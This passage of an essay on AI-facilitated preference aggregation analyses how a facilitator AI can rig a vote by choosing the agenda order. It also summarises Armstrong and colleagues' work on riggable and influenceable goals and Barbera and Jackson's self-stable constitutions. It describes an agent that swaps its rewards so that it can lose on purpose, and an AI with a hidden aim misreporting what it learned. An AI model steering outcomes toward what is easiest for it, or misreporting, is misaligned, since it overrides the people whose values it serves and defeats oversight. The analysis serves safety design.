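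A facilitator that chooses the order in which Ada, Bo and Cem vote on the plans can rig the result. Suppose it must carry out whichever plan wins, and settling is the easiest to carry out well. It then has a reason to favor settling, and can make it win by introducing it last. This works whichever way the cycle runs, so the facilitator does not need to know who prefers what.

If an outsider draws the order and the list is fixed, each plan wins a third of the time whatever the facilitator does, so the process is unriggable. An unriggable process may still not limit the facilitator enough. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin flip, and will get a reward if its side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it will get one if its side loses. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win,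 so the process is unriggable, but the agent now has the much easier task of losing on purpose. Similarly, if one draw decided both the order of the questions and which planet the facilitator had to manage, the facilitator could relabel the orders beforehand to match each planet with the plan that was easiest there.

To make the process uninfluenceable, designers could define the goal by what would have happened under a fixed procedure. Armstrong and colleagues compare some instructions about an envelope:

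- An AI that must maximize whatever someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago cannot influence its goal.
- If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the AI can write its own.
- If the goal is what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the AI on, the AI again has no influence, since writing a message of its own tells it nothing about that.

The designers could define people's extrapolated values as the result that a published agenda would have produced. The facilitator could then ask any other questions, in any order, but the answers would count only as evidence about that result.

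This removes the incentive to steer, provided that the AI actually pursues the goal defined this way. An AI with a hidden aim could still misreport what it had learned. Armstrong and colleagues also think that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the definition would have to be right from the start. This requirement conflicts with letting voters reopen their answers. Someone must also decide which parent the AI asks, since the AI can't. In the experiments, the fixed procedure was to ask the mother, so that choice decided the child's career whenever the parents disagreed.

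### Does the power only move?

Every safeguard so far requires someone to decide which options are on the list, when two options count as near-copies, how large a majority a proposal needs, or what the default is. A critic could object that these rules just move agenda power to the people who write them, without reducing it.

Some of these choices are easy to overlook. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers record only the majority's choice in each comparison and treat the rest as noise. Cleaning the data this way before fitting a reward model changes the voting rule from the Borda rule to the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many pairwise contests they win.

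The best reply is that people can make these choices openly and in advance. No human could review all the questions a facilitator might ask, since there could be millions and each could tilt the result, but a counting rule, a threshold and a default are short enough to review. If people settle these before anyone can simulate the voters, nobody can easily tell which rule would favor the outcome they prefer. This advantage shrinks once the designers have an AI that can predict the results of different rules, so they would need to commit early. It is also weaker for the list of options, which can be too long to inspect and may need additions as people learn more.

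Voters could choose the rule themselves, but they would need a rule for that vote too, and so on. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) suggests a way to stop this regress. In its model, a constitution consists of a voting rule for ordinary decisions and a rule for changing the constitution, which may be different. A constitution is *self-stable* if the society would not vote to change it under its own rules.

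Suppose A, B and C knew that the facilitator would use majority rule to lead them to (−5, −1). All three would vote to require unanimity instead, so a constitution that used majority rule both to choose outcomes and to change the voting rule would not be self-stable. A constitution that required unanimity for both would be self-stable, since none of them would want to return to majority rule. But it would probably also be self-stable if the default were B's ideal point, because B would veto any rule that put that outcome at risk.
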